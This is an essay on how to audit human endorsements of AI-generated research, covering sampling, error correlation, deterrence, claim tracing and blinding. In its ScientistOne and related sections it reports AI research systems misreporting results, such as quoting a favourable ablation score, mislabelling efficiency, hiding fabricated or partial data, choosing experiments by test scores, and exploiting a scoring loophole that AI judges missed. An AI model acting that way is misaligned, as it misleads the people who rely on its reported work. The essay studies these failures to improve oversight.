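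The audit result can be converted into a likelihood ratio for the endorsement. Suppose each check covers a whole paper, and 60% of papers are correct before endorsement, as in the invented example of the 100 papers. If a perfect auditor finds no errors in thirty checks, at least 90% of the endorsed papers are correct, so the ratio is at least 6. If the auditor catches only 30% of incorrect papers, the same result means that a third of the endorsed papers could be incorrect and the ratio could be as low as 1.3, no better than that of the endorser in the example.

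Auditing endorsed papers shows what share of them are incorrect, which is what most readers want to know. It doesn't show the false endorsement rate, which also depends on how many incorrect papers the endorser refused. To measure both, an auditor has to sample the refused papers too, so the endorser would need to keep a record of them. In the example, a perfect auditor with large samples would find errors in 34% of the endorsed papers and 61% of the refused ones. The auditor could then calculate the ratio of 1.3 from those figures and the number of papers in each group.

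An error rate can be hard to interpret when outsiders don't know how sensitive the checks are, as recent inspections of accounting firms show. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026) reports that the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies at the four largest firms fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the probability that chance explains the last drop at 1 in 14,000. Better auditing could explain it, but so could laxer inspection, and the Securities and Exchange Commission had replaced all but one of the board members of the PCAOB, which runs the inspections, and cut its budget. The post's author suspects laxity but concedes that this is speculation, because the inspection process is confidential.

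We can't tell from the reported rates alone whether the audits improved or the inspectors missed more deficiencies. If 25% of the audits were deficient in both years and the inspectors' sensitivity fell from 80% to 32%, they would have reported 20% and then 8%. An organisation that publishes audit results for research should therefore also publish an estimate of its auditors' sensitivity, which it can get by slipping known errors into the sample.

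### Rare errors that overturn a conclusion

Random checks are a poor way to find a single fatal error. Suppose only one of a paper's 200 claims is false, but the main conclusion depends on it. An auditor who never misjudges a claim would have a 5% chance of finding the error by checking ten claims at random, and would need to check 180 for a 90% chance. A clean audit of ten claims is therefore some evidence that the endorser is not generally careless, but almost no evidence that the paper is free of a fatal error.

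One remedy is to make load-bearing claims more likely to be drawn. If 20 of the 200 claims are load-bearing, and each is ten times as likely to be drawn as a minor claim, ten draws have about a 23% chance of including any given load-bearing claim. Another remedy is to stratify, which means dividing the list into groups and sampling each separately. An auditor who uses eight checks on the 20 load-bearing claims and two on the other 180 has a 40% chance of examining the fatal one. With 20 checks, the auditor could examine every load-bearing claim.

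Both remedies rely on someone recognising which claims the paper's conclusion depends on. If the authors didn't notice that it depends on a minor-looking claim about data cleaning, they will put that claim in the wrong group. The auditor should classify the claims, or at least be able to change the classification, and claims classed as minor should still have some chance of being selected.

The auditor can also check claims that look likely to be false, such as a surprisingly large effect or a result with missing logs. Bodkin and colleagues consider such risk cues important for detecting rare failures early. They would give auditors considerable discretion over what to examine, but would like some audits to be random or stratified so that trends are meaningful.

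The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps these two purposes apart. Its research programme examines a stratified random sample of about 15,000 tax returns a year, almost line by line. The IRS also audits far more returns because they look suspicious, 791,900 of them for 2014 according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022). It uses only the random sample to estimate how much tax people fail to report.

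*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used past IRS data to simulate using one set of audits for both purposes. Each method could audit 600 returns a year for nine simulated years. The bias is the average error in a method's estimate of average under-reporting, and the spread is how much that error varied between runs.

| How the method chose returns | Unreported tax found | Bias | Spread |
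|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted under-reporting | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| The same, with a 10% random share | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Known odds that rise with predicted risk | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Auditing only the most suspicious tax returns found the most money but gave the worst estimate for the whole population, because the model behind the estimate had learned mainly from suspicious returns and was inaccurate on the others. Choosing a small share of the audits at random removed more than half of this bias. The third method gave every return some chance of selection and weighted each result by the inverse of that chance. This removed nearly all of the bias, but the estimates varied widely from run to run.

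Suppose an auditor randomly checks 10 of 20 load-bearing claims and finds two false, then randomly checks 9 of 180 minor claims and finds one false. The raw error rate is 3 in 19, or 16%. But each load-bearing claim in the sample represents two on the full list, and each minor claim represents 20. The weighted estimate is therefore 2 × 2 + 1 × 20 = 24 false claims out of 200, or 12%.

When an auditor picks a claim on suspicion, its chance of selection is unknown, so it can't be weighted correctly. Estimating an error rate therefore requires spending some of the budget on random checks. The chance of selection need only be known and above zero for every claim, as in the third method, but a purely random share is simpler to run and explain. It also finds kinds of error that nobody has thought to look for. Risk cues drawn from human mistakes could steer auditors away from mistakes that only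 AI agents make.

### Errors that come in groups

Bodkin and colleagues assume in their table that failures are independent. Failures in AI-generated research may well not be, since agents that share weights are likely to make the same mistakes.

Errors can be easier to detect when they are concentrated in a few lists of claims. Suppose the average error rate across many lists is 10%. If every list has that rate, four randomly chosen claims, checked perfectly, have a 34% chance of revealing an error in any given list. If instead half the claims in one list in five are false and the other lists have no errors, four checks will find an error in a bad list 94% of the time. A mistake that an agent repeats everywhere is among the easiest for a random audit to find, provided the auditor can recognise it.

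A clean result is less informative when the auditor takes many claims from a few papers, which is tempting because each new paper takes time to understand. Suppose 30 clean checks come from only three papers, and the claims in each paper are either all correct or all wrong. The auditor has effectively made three checks, and the error rate could be as high as 63% rather than 10%. Most cases are less extreme, and survey statisticians adjust for the grouping by dividing the number of checks by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of claims from each paper and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With ten claims per paper and a correlation of 0.3, 30 checks are as informative as about eight independent ones. It is better to check a few claims in each of many papers.

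The most damaging correlation is between the author's mistakes and the auditor's. An auditor with a sensitivity of 50% could have an even chance of noticing any false claim, or could always notice half of the possible kinds of error and never the other half. If 10% of claims are false, 45 checks have a 90% chance of finding an error in the first case. In the second, if all the false claims are of one kind, the average chance is about 50%, and more checks by the same auditor will not raise it.

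Queen and colleagues saw a small instance of this when all three AI auditors missed an omission in an AI system's report. The report didn't warn that the system had used the same data both to choose a model and to evaluate it. The evidence was scattered across the records of separate experiments, so the cause may have been poor record-keeping rather than a shared blind spot. Either way, a fourth auditor of the same kind would probably have missed the omission too. Using people, or models from another developer, for some of the checks is likely to help more than adding checks.

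### Whether audits make endorsers more careful

An audit programme could measure an endorser's error rate accurately without changing it. For deterrence, the endorser has to expect carelessness to cost more than it saves. If an endorser gains *g* by signing false work, faces an audit with probability *a*, and loses *L* when an auditor recognises the error, carelessness stops paying when

*a* × *s* × *L* > *g*

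With a 5% chance of audit and a sensitivity of 80%, the loss from getting caught must exceed 25 times the gain from skipping a proper reading to deter it. If skipping the reading saves two days, the penalty must be equivalent to losing more than 50 days.

That condition applies when an endorser signs something false. Someone who signs without reading doesn't know whether the work is false, and often it will be fine. If a proper reading would catch an error in one paper out of five, the loss has to exceed 125 times the gain. Penalties that large would also fall on careful endorsers who made an honest mistake, and might discourage them from endorsing anything. An organisation could avoid some of this by penalising a high error rate over many audits instead of a single error.

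Because the condition multiplies the potential loss by the probability of an audit, a large loss has little effect if audits are very rare. Consistent with this, in Buenos Aires hospitals, higher pay, which gives staff more to lose, reduced corruption in purchasing only when an audit was reasonably likely. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites that result and reports the experiment that comes closest to auditing endorsers.

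In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who certified their pollution levels. Independent measurements showed that these auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen half of 473 plants, Duflo and colleagues assigned the auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and had an independent agency remeasure a random sample of the readings. Everyone knew the chance of a recheck was 20%, but the visits were unannounced. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. Auditors at these plants were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the plants reduced their pollution.

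The same auditors reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules than at the others, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. But the rechecks were part of a package, so the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the new payment rules. The auditors also seem to have known how to get the right answer, though some had probably not bothered to take a reading. A penalty can make an endorser spend longer on a paper, but it can't help if the endorser would miss the error anyway.

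Tax research offers much more data on how people behave after an audit. Random audits allow a clean comparison because chance decides who is audited. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2023) covers more than 53,000 UK tax returns and finds that audits raised reported tax for five years, but only among people whose returns contained errors. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues) finds that in randomly selected US audits, this later change in behaviour brought in at least three times as much revenue as the audit itself.

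Superficial audits can backfire. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) compares self-employed Americans after an audit with similar people who were not audited. When the audit began before the next year's return, a face-to-face examination raised reported tax by an average of 42% over two years, while an audit by post lowered it by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second. Audits by post that began later raised it by 26% in the first year, and Beer and colleagues cannot explain the difference. They also cite earlier findings that people became less compliant after an audit failed to detect what they had hidden. An auditor with low sensitivity might similarly teach endorsers not to worry about audits.

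Most of these tax results concern people who have already been audited. Research audits would check only a small share of endorsements, so they would depend more on how the threat of an audit affects everyone else. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, simulated random audits among 100 competing laboratories. Laboratories that published more were more likely to have successors, which inherited their habits. Without audits, quality collapsed in 99.8% of runs. Auditing 1.94% of papers prevented the collapse in 95% of runs, at an estimated cost of $169 per published paper.

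Barnett and colleagues built deterrence into their simulation instead of testing it. Each audit automatically made the laboratory and its close relations work harder, and when the researchers removed that response, the audits achieved almost nothing. Closing the worst laboratories was unnecessary. The audits failed in every run where laboratories started with low effort. Barnett and colleagues think this may be the current situation, in which case the real world might need far more audits than they estimated.

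## Checking a sampled claim and questioning its endorser

How much a random audit reveals depends on the auditor's sensitivity, which depends on how the auditor examines a sampled claim and what records the authors kept.

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra et al., 2026) contains a real case that illustrates the steps. It reports an audit of 75 papers that five automated research systems wrote about five computing problems. One problem, Prism, is to find a good way to place language models on a set of graphics processors. A fixed program scores each solution, and higher scores are better. A paper by AI Scientist-v2, a system from Sakana AI, reported a Prism score of 25.39.

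### Stating the claim

The auditor first writes the claim in a form that specific evidence could contradict. "Our method scores 25.39 on Prism" contains at least three claims: that the submitted code implements the method in the paper, that this code scored 25.39, and that the score came from the official scoring program. Any of them could be false while the others are true.

Meng and colleagues sort claims by the evidence they need. A numerical claim must be traceable to a recorded output, such as an execution log, and a methodological claim must be traceable to the code that carries out the method. For a citation claim, the cited publication must exist and contain what the paper attributes to it. A conclusion claim, such as "our method beats the baseline by 5%", must follow from the numerical and methodological claims it is based on.

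The wording of the question can change the verdict. In one experiment in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), an AI auditor read programs that were each written to solve one step of a larger scientific problem. When the task description opened with the whole problem, the auditor objected to 69% of the correct programs in at least one of eight readings, sometimes because a single step did not solve the whole problem. When Dong reworded the description to name the step, that figure fell to 36% for the same programs. The share of defective programs that drew an objection also fell, from 88% to 73%. An objection therefore became better evidence of a defect, but the absence of any objection was about as informative as before.

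### Tracing the claim to its evidence

Next, the auditor looks for the record that the claim rests on. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose calling an AI research system auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with much less effort than it took to generate them, using only the output, the cited sources and a structured record of how the two connect. The record is a graph whose nodes are sources, reasoning steps and claims. Each link is labelled with a relation, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and an auditor can follow the links back from a claim to everything it depends on.

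They define four measures of auditability:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to sources, divided by all claims |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source really supports the claim, divided by all citations |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the system reports, divided by all such conflicts |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify one claim |

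A program can compute coverage from the graph. Soundness is harder to measure, because someone or something has to judge whether the cited sources support each claim, and that judgement is much of the audit. Measuring contradiction transparency requires a list of the conflicts the system left out. Audit effort may be the most useful of the four for planning, since an auditor with 40 hours can check 80 claims at 30 minutes each, but only ten at four hours each.

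An ordinary log often isn't enough to check a claim. Rasheed and colleagues describe a case in which an earlier version of the AI Scientist tried to make neural network training more efficient. Its method raised accuracy but used 23% more computation and took 18% longer, yet the resulting paper reported "improved training efficiency". The logs recorded what had run, but not why the system treated higher accuracy as efficiency. Independent evaluators spent hours reading code and logs to work out what had happened.

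The Prism score was easier to trace. The code that AI Scientist-v2 submitted had scored 22.79. Meng and colleagues found the 25.39 in a summary of ablation experiments, which remove one component of a method at a time to see what it contributes, so the higher score belonged to a version with a component missing. The model that wrote the paper had received summaries from every stage of the project and had used the most favourable number. Seven of this system's papers had scores that did not match, and in four of those the score came from the wrong stage.

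### Rerunning the analysis

Tracing can show that a number came from a particular file, but the file may be wrong. Dong tested this with reported results whose true values were known from rerunning the code. An automatic check that every number matched its source caught all 49 cases in which the report, the results file and the log disagreed, but none of the 25 in which all three contained the same wrong result. An AI auditor that read the material objected to 23 of those 25 and identified the actual fault in 21.

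Rerunning the code would expose such a fabrication, because the new result would not match the old one. Rasheed and colleagues count it against a system if auditors must rerun experiments to verify its claims. Avoiding reruns is a sensible goal for routine checks, since they can be expensive. But without any reruns, an audit programme has to rely on an auditor's judgement to catch a consistent fabrication, so it should rerun the analysis for at least some of the claims it samples.

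The auditor should decide before a rerun how large a difference to accept, or there will be a temptation to excuse whatever difference appears. Meng and colleagues ran the scoring program five times for each solution and accepted a difference of up to

tolerance = max(1%, 3σ / |s̄|)

where s̄ is the average of the repeated scores and σ is their standard deviation. The reported Prism score was 11% higher than the score of the submitted code. Random variation could excuse a gap that large only if the standard deviation were nearly 4% of the average.

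A rerun can fail even when the original claim was true. Several solutions from a system called AutoResearchClaw crashed because they needed helper files that were missing when the auditors ran them separately. One AI Scientist-v2 solution scored 26.26 with a tuning step and 22.34 when a setting on the auditors' computer switched that step off. Both failures are a problem for anyone who wants to use the code, but neither shows that the authors misreported what they saw.

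A matching number also does not show that the rest of the paper is accurate. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score within about 3% of the rerun, only just outside the tolerance. It attributed the score to an algorithm with a special encoding for detecting conflicts and a fast approximate cost model, but the submitted code contained neither. An auditor who sampled only the numerical claim would have found a small discrepancy and missed that the paper described a different algorithm from the one in the code.

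Meng and colleagues ran four checks on every paper. They reran the code to verify the score, looked for code that broke the rules of the task, searched scholarly databases for each reference, and compared the described method with the code. AI models made the judgements about rules and methods by majority vote.

| System | Score matched | Code broke the rules | References not found | Method matched code |
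|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Meng and colleagues built ScientistOne themselves and designed it to keep the evidence these checks test for, so its good results are not surprising. They also had to adapt the other four systems to tasks they were not designed for. They say this mismatch explains most of AI Scientist-v2's rule violations and part of its poor result on methods.

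The count of zero rule violations for ScientistOne also shows how a check can miss a known fault. On one task, solutions from three systems, including ScientistOne, exploited the same gap in the scoring program by moving values between the columns of a table. Only one of five AI judges objected to ScientistOne's solution, and two objected to DeepScientist's. Neither was a majority, so both papers were counted as clean. Human reviewers confirmed the problems that the first three checks reported, but nobody measured how many problems the checks missed.

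The audit does not test conclusion claims, and its reference check establishes only that a cited work exists. These are serious gaps for alignment research, where the most important claim is often a conclusion, such as that a model is not scheming.

### Recording a verdict

In one of their experiments, Queen and colleagues had AI auditors label each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. These labels would suit human auditors too. A claim is supported if the evidence bears it out as worded, misrepresented if the evidence contradicts it, and uncertain if the available records cannot settle the matter. The Prism score, for example, was misrepresented. If a program crashes because a file is missing, the auditor should label its score uncertain until somebody supplies the file.

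A claim can be "supported", meaning that it matches its records, and still be false if the experiment was badly designed or the benchmark measured the wrong thing. Queen and colleagues therefore describe their results as a measure of how well auditors detect errors in research records, not of scientific correctness.

How an audit counts uncertain claims can make an enormous difference to the error rate it reports. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, audited three existing research systems and their own system, Xcientist, on three research tasks. They checked whether ideas matched the sources cited for them, whether the code matched the ideas, and whether the conclusions matched the experiments. Their counts add up as follows:

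| | Checks | Confirmed mismatches | Could not be decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three existing systems | 344 | 14 | 172 |
| Xcientist | 362 | 3 | 26 |

Between 4% and 54% of the existing systems' claims could be false, depending on how many of the undecided claims are false. For Xcientist, the range is 1% to 8%. Most of the difference therefore comes from Xcientist's better records, and only a little from fewer confirmed errors. Wang and colleagues made these checks with a fixed budget, so more work might have settled some of the undecided cases.

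An audit report should give all three counts instead of a single error rate. If uncertain claims did not count against an endorser, the endorser could improve their results by keeping worse records.

### What the records add

The number of claims an auditor can settle depends largely on which of a paper's artifacts, such as data and code, are available. The SCORE programme tried to reproduce published social science results by repeating the original analysis on the original data. It approximately reproduced the results of 91% of papers that shared their data and code, but only 38% of those for which the team had to rebuild the dataset from its sources. Authors who share their files may also be more careful, so sharing probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A failure with a rebuilt dataset is also hard to interpret, because the original paper may be wrong or the team may have rebuilt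 the data differently.

AI-generated papers can omit what an auditor needs to know. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave two automated research systems an invented classification task and deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so an honest method could be expected to reach at most about 80% or 70% accuracy. AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs, though it had not looked at the test answers. In some runs it had used only part of the data or made up a new dataset, and the final paper did not always mention this.

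Both systems also let test results influence which experiment they reported, which inflates the reported performance. To show this, Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step five candidate experiments and swapped their test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. AI Scientist-v2 never chose that candidate before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Readers can't detect this from a paper that presents only the winning experiment.

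To find out how much logs and code help an auditor, Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect four faults: choosing convenient benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and selecting the best result after the fact. For each fault, the model judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The researchers gave it either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

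| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty projects flagged | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects flagged | 44% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 51% | 74% |
| Likelihood ratio of a clean verdict | 1.05 | 3.2 |

In the last row, a clean verdict counts as an endorsement, and the ratio is the share of sound projects that received one divided by the share of faulty projects that did. With the paper alone, the ratio is so close to 1 that a clean verdict is almost no evidence that a project is sound. The same problem affects any AI reviewer that reads only the finished paper. With the artifacts, a clean verdict is about as informative as a careful human reader's endorsement under the most generous estimate.

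These figures probably overstate the auditor's ability in one respect, because its instructions specified which fault to look for. The researchers also had to insert some of the faults by hand and change the logs to match, and real faults may leave less evidence. On the other hand, the auditor was a relatively small model from 2025.

A stronger model did much better in Queen and colleagues' experiment. They extracted 50 claims from a report by DiscoveryAgent, their own research system, altered 25 of them, and asked the model to find the altered ones. With access to the records, the model scored 0.965 on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct (1 is perfect). With only the report, it scored 0.27. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67, so the model must have missed most of the altered claims when it had no records.

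The records also have to be organised. The researchers altered claims from a report by another system, Kosmos. In one, they raised the share of objects in a dataset with measurements in one colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. The obvious summary of the dataset only pointed to another file with the correct figure, and three of six auditors missed the error.

### The DiscoveryAgent study

In a test by Queen and colleagues, human reviewers who had research records and an AI audit agent found fourteen times as many planted errors as reviewers who had only the paper and its code, but the details of the test make this result less striking.

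The paper described a real DiscoveryAgent project on predicting the effects of protein mutations. Language models proposed 75 false statements to insert. The researchers discarded duplicates, errors that were easy to spot and errors that nobody could reasonably find in an hour, which left 36. They randomly assigned eight participants to two groups of four. Participants all had an hour to review the same paper and kept their own time.

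The group with the agent also produced more accurate findings, with 42% matching a planted error, compared with 5% in the other group. A language model classified the matches without information about which group each finding came from, and five repeated runs gave the same result for 53 of the 54 findings.

Four people per group is too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably, and one unusually good or bad reviewer could change the estimate a great deal. The comparison group worked without the audit agent, but the researchers also told its members not to use any AI tools and did not give them the records of the research process. Some of the planted errors may have contradicted only those records, in which case this group could not have confirmed them. The study therefore can't separate the value of the audit agent from the value of the records, or of having any AI help at all. A more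 realistic comparison group would have had the paper, the code and whatever AI tools its members normally used.

Even the better-equipped reviewers found only 3.5 of the 36 errors on average, or about 10%. They had an hour to search a whole paper, while an auditor who has drawn one claim can spend the hour on that claim, so this figure is not the sensitivity of a random audit. But it suggests that an endorser with a good audit tool and a free afternoon would still miss many of the paper's errors.

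The agent made mistakes too. In one session it reported that two numbers were inconsistent, then withdrew the objection after the reviewer pointed to a figure showing that they measured different things. The reviewer had to understand the paper well enough to argue with the agent.

### Questioning the people responsible

Tracing and rerunning test the research but don't show whether the endorser understood it. Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, in which auditors ask the people responsible for AI-generated work to explain it without AI help. They designed the procedure for AI companies, where the work might be a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is responsible for all of it, however much an AI did, so their position is much like an endorser's.

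They worry that human attention isn't keeping up with the volume of AI output, and offer some evidence from open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by 64% for changes with detectable AI use, and by 54% for other changes. Over the same period, the amount of code from a typical regular contributor nearly tripled. Reviewers may therefore have been writing about as many comments as before, spread over far more code. Comments are only a rough measure of understanding, but reviewers probably don't know each line as well as they used to.

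The auditors need expertise comparable to the staff's, and months of access to internal code and records. They choose work to audit because it is important, because there are warning signs, or at random. Before telling anyone, they read the design documents, code, results and history, and prepare questions. At this stage they may drop a case if the records already show good understanding, unless it was drawn at random. They then tell the team, and hold the meeting too soon afterward for anyone to learn the material from scratch. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the company must put the work on hold.

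The meeting resembles a doctoral oral examination and might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it fails and what changed during the project. They may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to analyse anything or compose answers. They must say if they learned something only after approving the work, because the audit concerns what they understood when they approved it. The auditors can depart from their prepared questions to find out whether an answer is rehearsed.

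The required depth varies with the subject:

| Depth | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, the research process |
| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of results |
| Limited | The inner workings of models and the root causes of their behaviour |

Contributors don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does any better than the rest of the field can, so they can pass even though nobody fully understands these systems.

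To pass, the team must have someone who can adequately answer each question on the subjects that require deep understanding, and at least one member who has given the findings and analysis due consideration. If the team has a gap in a less important part, it passes conditionally, with a deadline for closing the gap. If it has a single critical gap or a general pattern of weak understanding, it fails. The company must then halt the release of any system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

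Bodkin and colleagues want to protect individuals from disciplinary action and bad performance reviews, so that they will be candid and the company won't make scapegoats of them. This protection also weakens the deterrent for individual endorsers, because the organisation bears most of the loss. One compromise would be to publish the grade next to the endorsement, which would affect the endorser's reputation but not their job.

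The procedure would need another change to test endorsements. A team can pass even if each member understands only part of the work, which is reasonable for a large project. But a reader who sees one name under an endorsement will assume that person understood what they signed. A sole endorser should therefore have to answer questions alone, and a group should state who vouches for which part.

No company has yet tried a comprehension audit, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading criteria as immature. Nobody knows how often two teams of auditors would give the same grade, or how often a confident speaker could bluff through 90 minutes of questions.

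### What a pass shows about correctness

A person can understand a result that is wrong, as nineteenth-century physicists understood the theory of the aether. Someone could have explained every design decision behind the Prism paper and shown how the code worked without knowing that the reported score came from a different version. The proposed standard makes this more likely because it requires deep understanding of the design but only familiarity with the findings. An auditor could catch the problem by asking which run produced the score, but only if they thought to ask.

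A person can also correctly endorse a result they don't understand. Nobody could have followed all 17 million lines of the original Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the people who certified it had excellent grounds. They needed to understand the formal statement and the checking software. An audit that asked them to explain the argument would have failed some very reliable endorsers, so auditors should ask about the endorser's actual grounds for signing.

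A pass therefore says something about correctness only if endorsers who understand a paper catch more of its errors. Suppose an endorser understands half of the papers they read, and understands correct and incorrect ones equally often. They notice a fatal error 50% of the time in papers they understand and 10% of the time in the others. Using the earlier formula, in which the likelihood ratio is 1 / (1 − *d*) and *d* is the chance of noticing the error, their endorsements have these ratios:

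| What the reader knows | Chance of noticing a fatal error | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No comprehension audit | 30% | 1.4 |
| The endorser passed | 50% | 2.0 |
| The endorser failed | 10% | 1.1 |

The example assumes that the audit always correctly identifies whether an endorser understands the paper. Even so, a pass raises the ratio only to 2, because an endorser who understands a paper still misses half of the fatal errors. If understanding did not affect the chance of noticing an error, all three ratios would be the same and a reader would learn nothing about correctness from the audit.

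Some indirect evidence suggests that understanding helps. Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who used AI while learning a new software library understood its concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding bugs. They also cite a finding that software has fewer defects after release when more people take part in reviewing it. Neither study tested whether people who can explain a piece of research are better at telling whether it is true.

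To test this, researchers could plant errors in some papers, have people decide whether to endorse each paper, and then give everyone a comprehension audit that didn't mention the errors. If those who passed had endorsed fewer of the faulty papers than those who failed, the difference would indicate how much more to trust an endorsement from someone who passes.

### Whether accountability makes people check more

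Bodkin and colleagues expect a second benefit, that people will check AI-generated work more carefully if they know they may have to explain it. They support this with one sentence about a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions tried harder to verify them and showed less automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without question. The finding is relevant, but it concerns how accountable people felt. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, so imposing accountability from outside might not have the same effect.

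Evidence from other fields suggests that the form of accountability matters. Medical reviewers who had to sign their reports found no more planted errors than anonymous reviewers did. Pollution auditors in Gujarat became much more truthful when they faced random rechecks, although the reform also changed who paid them. A signature exposes a reviewer to blame only if somebody later discovers a mistake, which may seem unlikely. A recheck makes discovery much more likely, and so would an oral examination on short notice.

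However, the examination would reward endorsers for preparing to explain the work, not directly for finding out whether it is true. An endorser who expects questions about architecture and design may study those and never rerun the analysis. An auditor could counter this by asking what the endorser did to try to disprove the result and checking the answer against the records.

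## Hiding whether an AI produced the work

Endorsers who expect to answer for a paper may check it more carefully, but they may still rate it lower or higher because an AI wrote it. Blinded review can prevent this by hiding whether an AI produced the work. This is similar to hiding authors' names, but it can be harder because signs of an AI's involvement may appear on every page.

### What blinding removes and what it leaves

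A reviewer might give a paper 6 out of 10 if they believe a colleague wrote it, but 5 if they know an AI did. The lost point depends only on the paper's origin, so a reviewer who doesn't know the origin can't deduct it. Blinding works equally well against the opposite bias, such as an enthusiast's assumption that a strong model doesn't make careless mistakes.

Blinding can't hide fluent writing, because the writing is part of the paper. A blinded reviewer who takes clear prose as a sign of careful research will make that mistake whoever wrote it. AI reviewers can have the same weakness. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites evidence that rhetorical revision alone can change their scores. Blinding could even make fluency more persuasive, because reviewers who don't know whether a language model wrote the text don't know whether to discount its polish.

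Nor does removing the bias necessarily make an endorsement more informative. Take the endorser from the invented example, who approves 85% of correct papers and 65% of incorrect ones, and assume that the scores they give each group follow bell curves with the same spread. If they shift every AI paper's score by half a standard deviation, their approval rates for AI papers change as follows:

| Treatment of AI papers | Correct papers endorsed | Incorrect papers endorsed | Likelihood ratio |
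|---|---|---|---|
| Marked up | 94% | 81% | 1.15 |
| No bias | 85% | 65% | 1.31 |
| Marked down | 70% | 45% | 1.55 |

The prejudiced endorser's approval is the most informative because this endorser is stricter. They could get the same ratio without prejudice by being equally strict with everyone. Either way, they would refuse 30% of the correct AI papers instead of 15%. Blinding makes an endorser apply one standard to all papers, which is fairer to authors, but it doesn't help the endorser tell correct work from incorrect work.

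### The steps of blinding

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) took unusual care over blinding in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, which compared research ideas from human experts with ideas from a language model. Every idea followed a template with fields for the title, problem, motivation, method, experiment plan, test examples and fallback plan, which made it harder to recognise an author by what they included or left out. For each topic that a human expert chose, the researchers also generated an AI idea, in case the model tended towards safer topics.

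Next, a language model rewrote all the ideas in one style. Because a rewrite can change the content, Si checked each human idea by hand to make sure nothing was missing. The AI ideas averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902, a difference that style normalisation couldn't remove without adding or cutting content.

Organisers then remove whatever identifies the origin, such as names, acknowledgements and any statement about AI use. Layout can also reveal the origin. In *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026), ten experts rated five AI-generated papers alongside 15 published human ones, after the researchers had removed the human papers' original templates, fonts and layouts. Execution logs usually reveal that an agent did the work, so a reviewer who needs them can't stay blind.

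The last step is to test whether reviewers can still guess which work an AI produced. In a small test by Si and colleagues, experts trying to tell AI ideas from human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But a small test is weak evidence that blinding worked, since ten right guesses out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Organisers should report accuracy for human and AI work separately, because a reviewer who always answers "AI" will be right about every AI paper. They should also ask for guesses only after the scores are in, because a reviewer who has just decided that an AI wrote a proposal is no longer judging it blind.

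### How often reviewers see through it

In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers on 32 one-page proposals for eight real projects. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote one proposal, and ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote another from the same title, background and goal. The models dated from mid-2025, and the researchers used the models' first answers unedited. Every proposal followed a template that allowed at most five steps and 300 words for the methodology. ChatGPT also corrected the spelling and grammar of the human proposals, so that mistakes would not reveal that a person wrote them.

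Four faculty members and senior postdocs, all co-authors of the study, judged every proposal. They correctly identified 79% of the AI proposals and 72% of the human ones, so they were 2.8 times as likely to answer "AI" for an AI proposal as for a human one (79% versus 28%). Individual reviewers' accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%.

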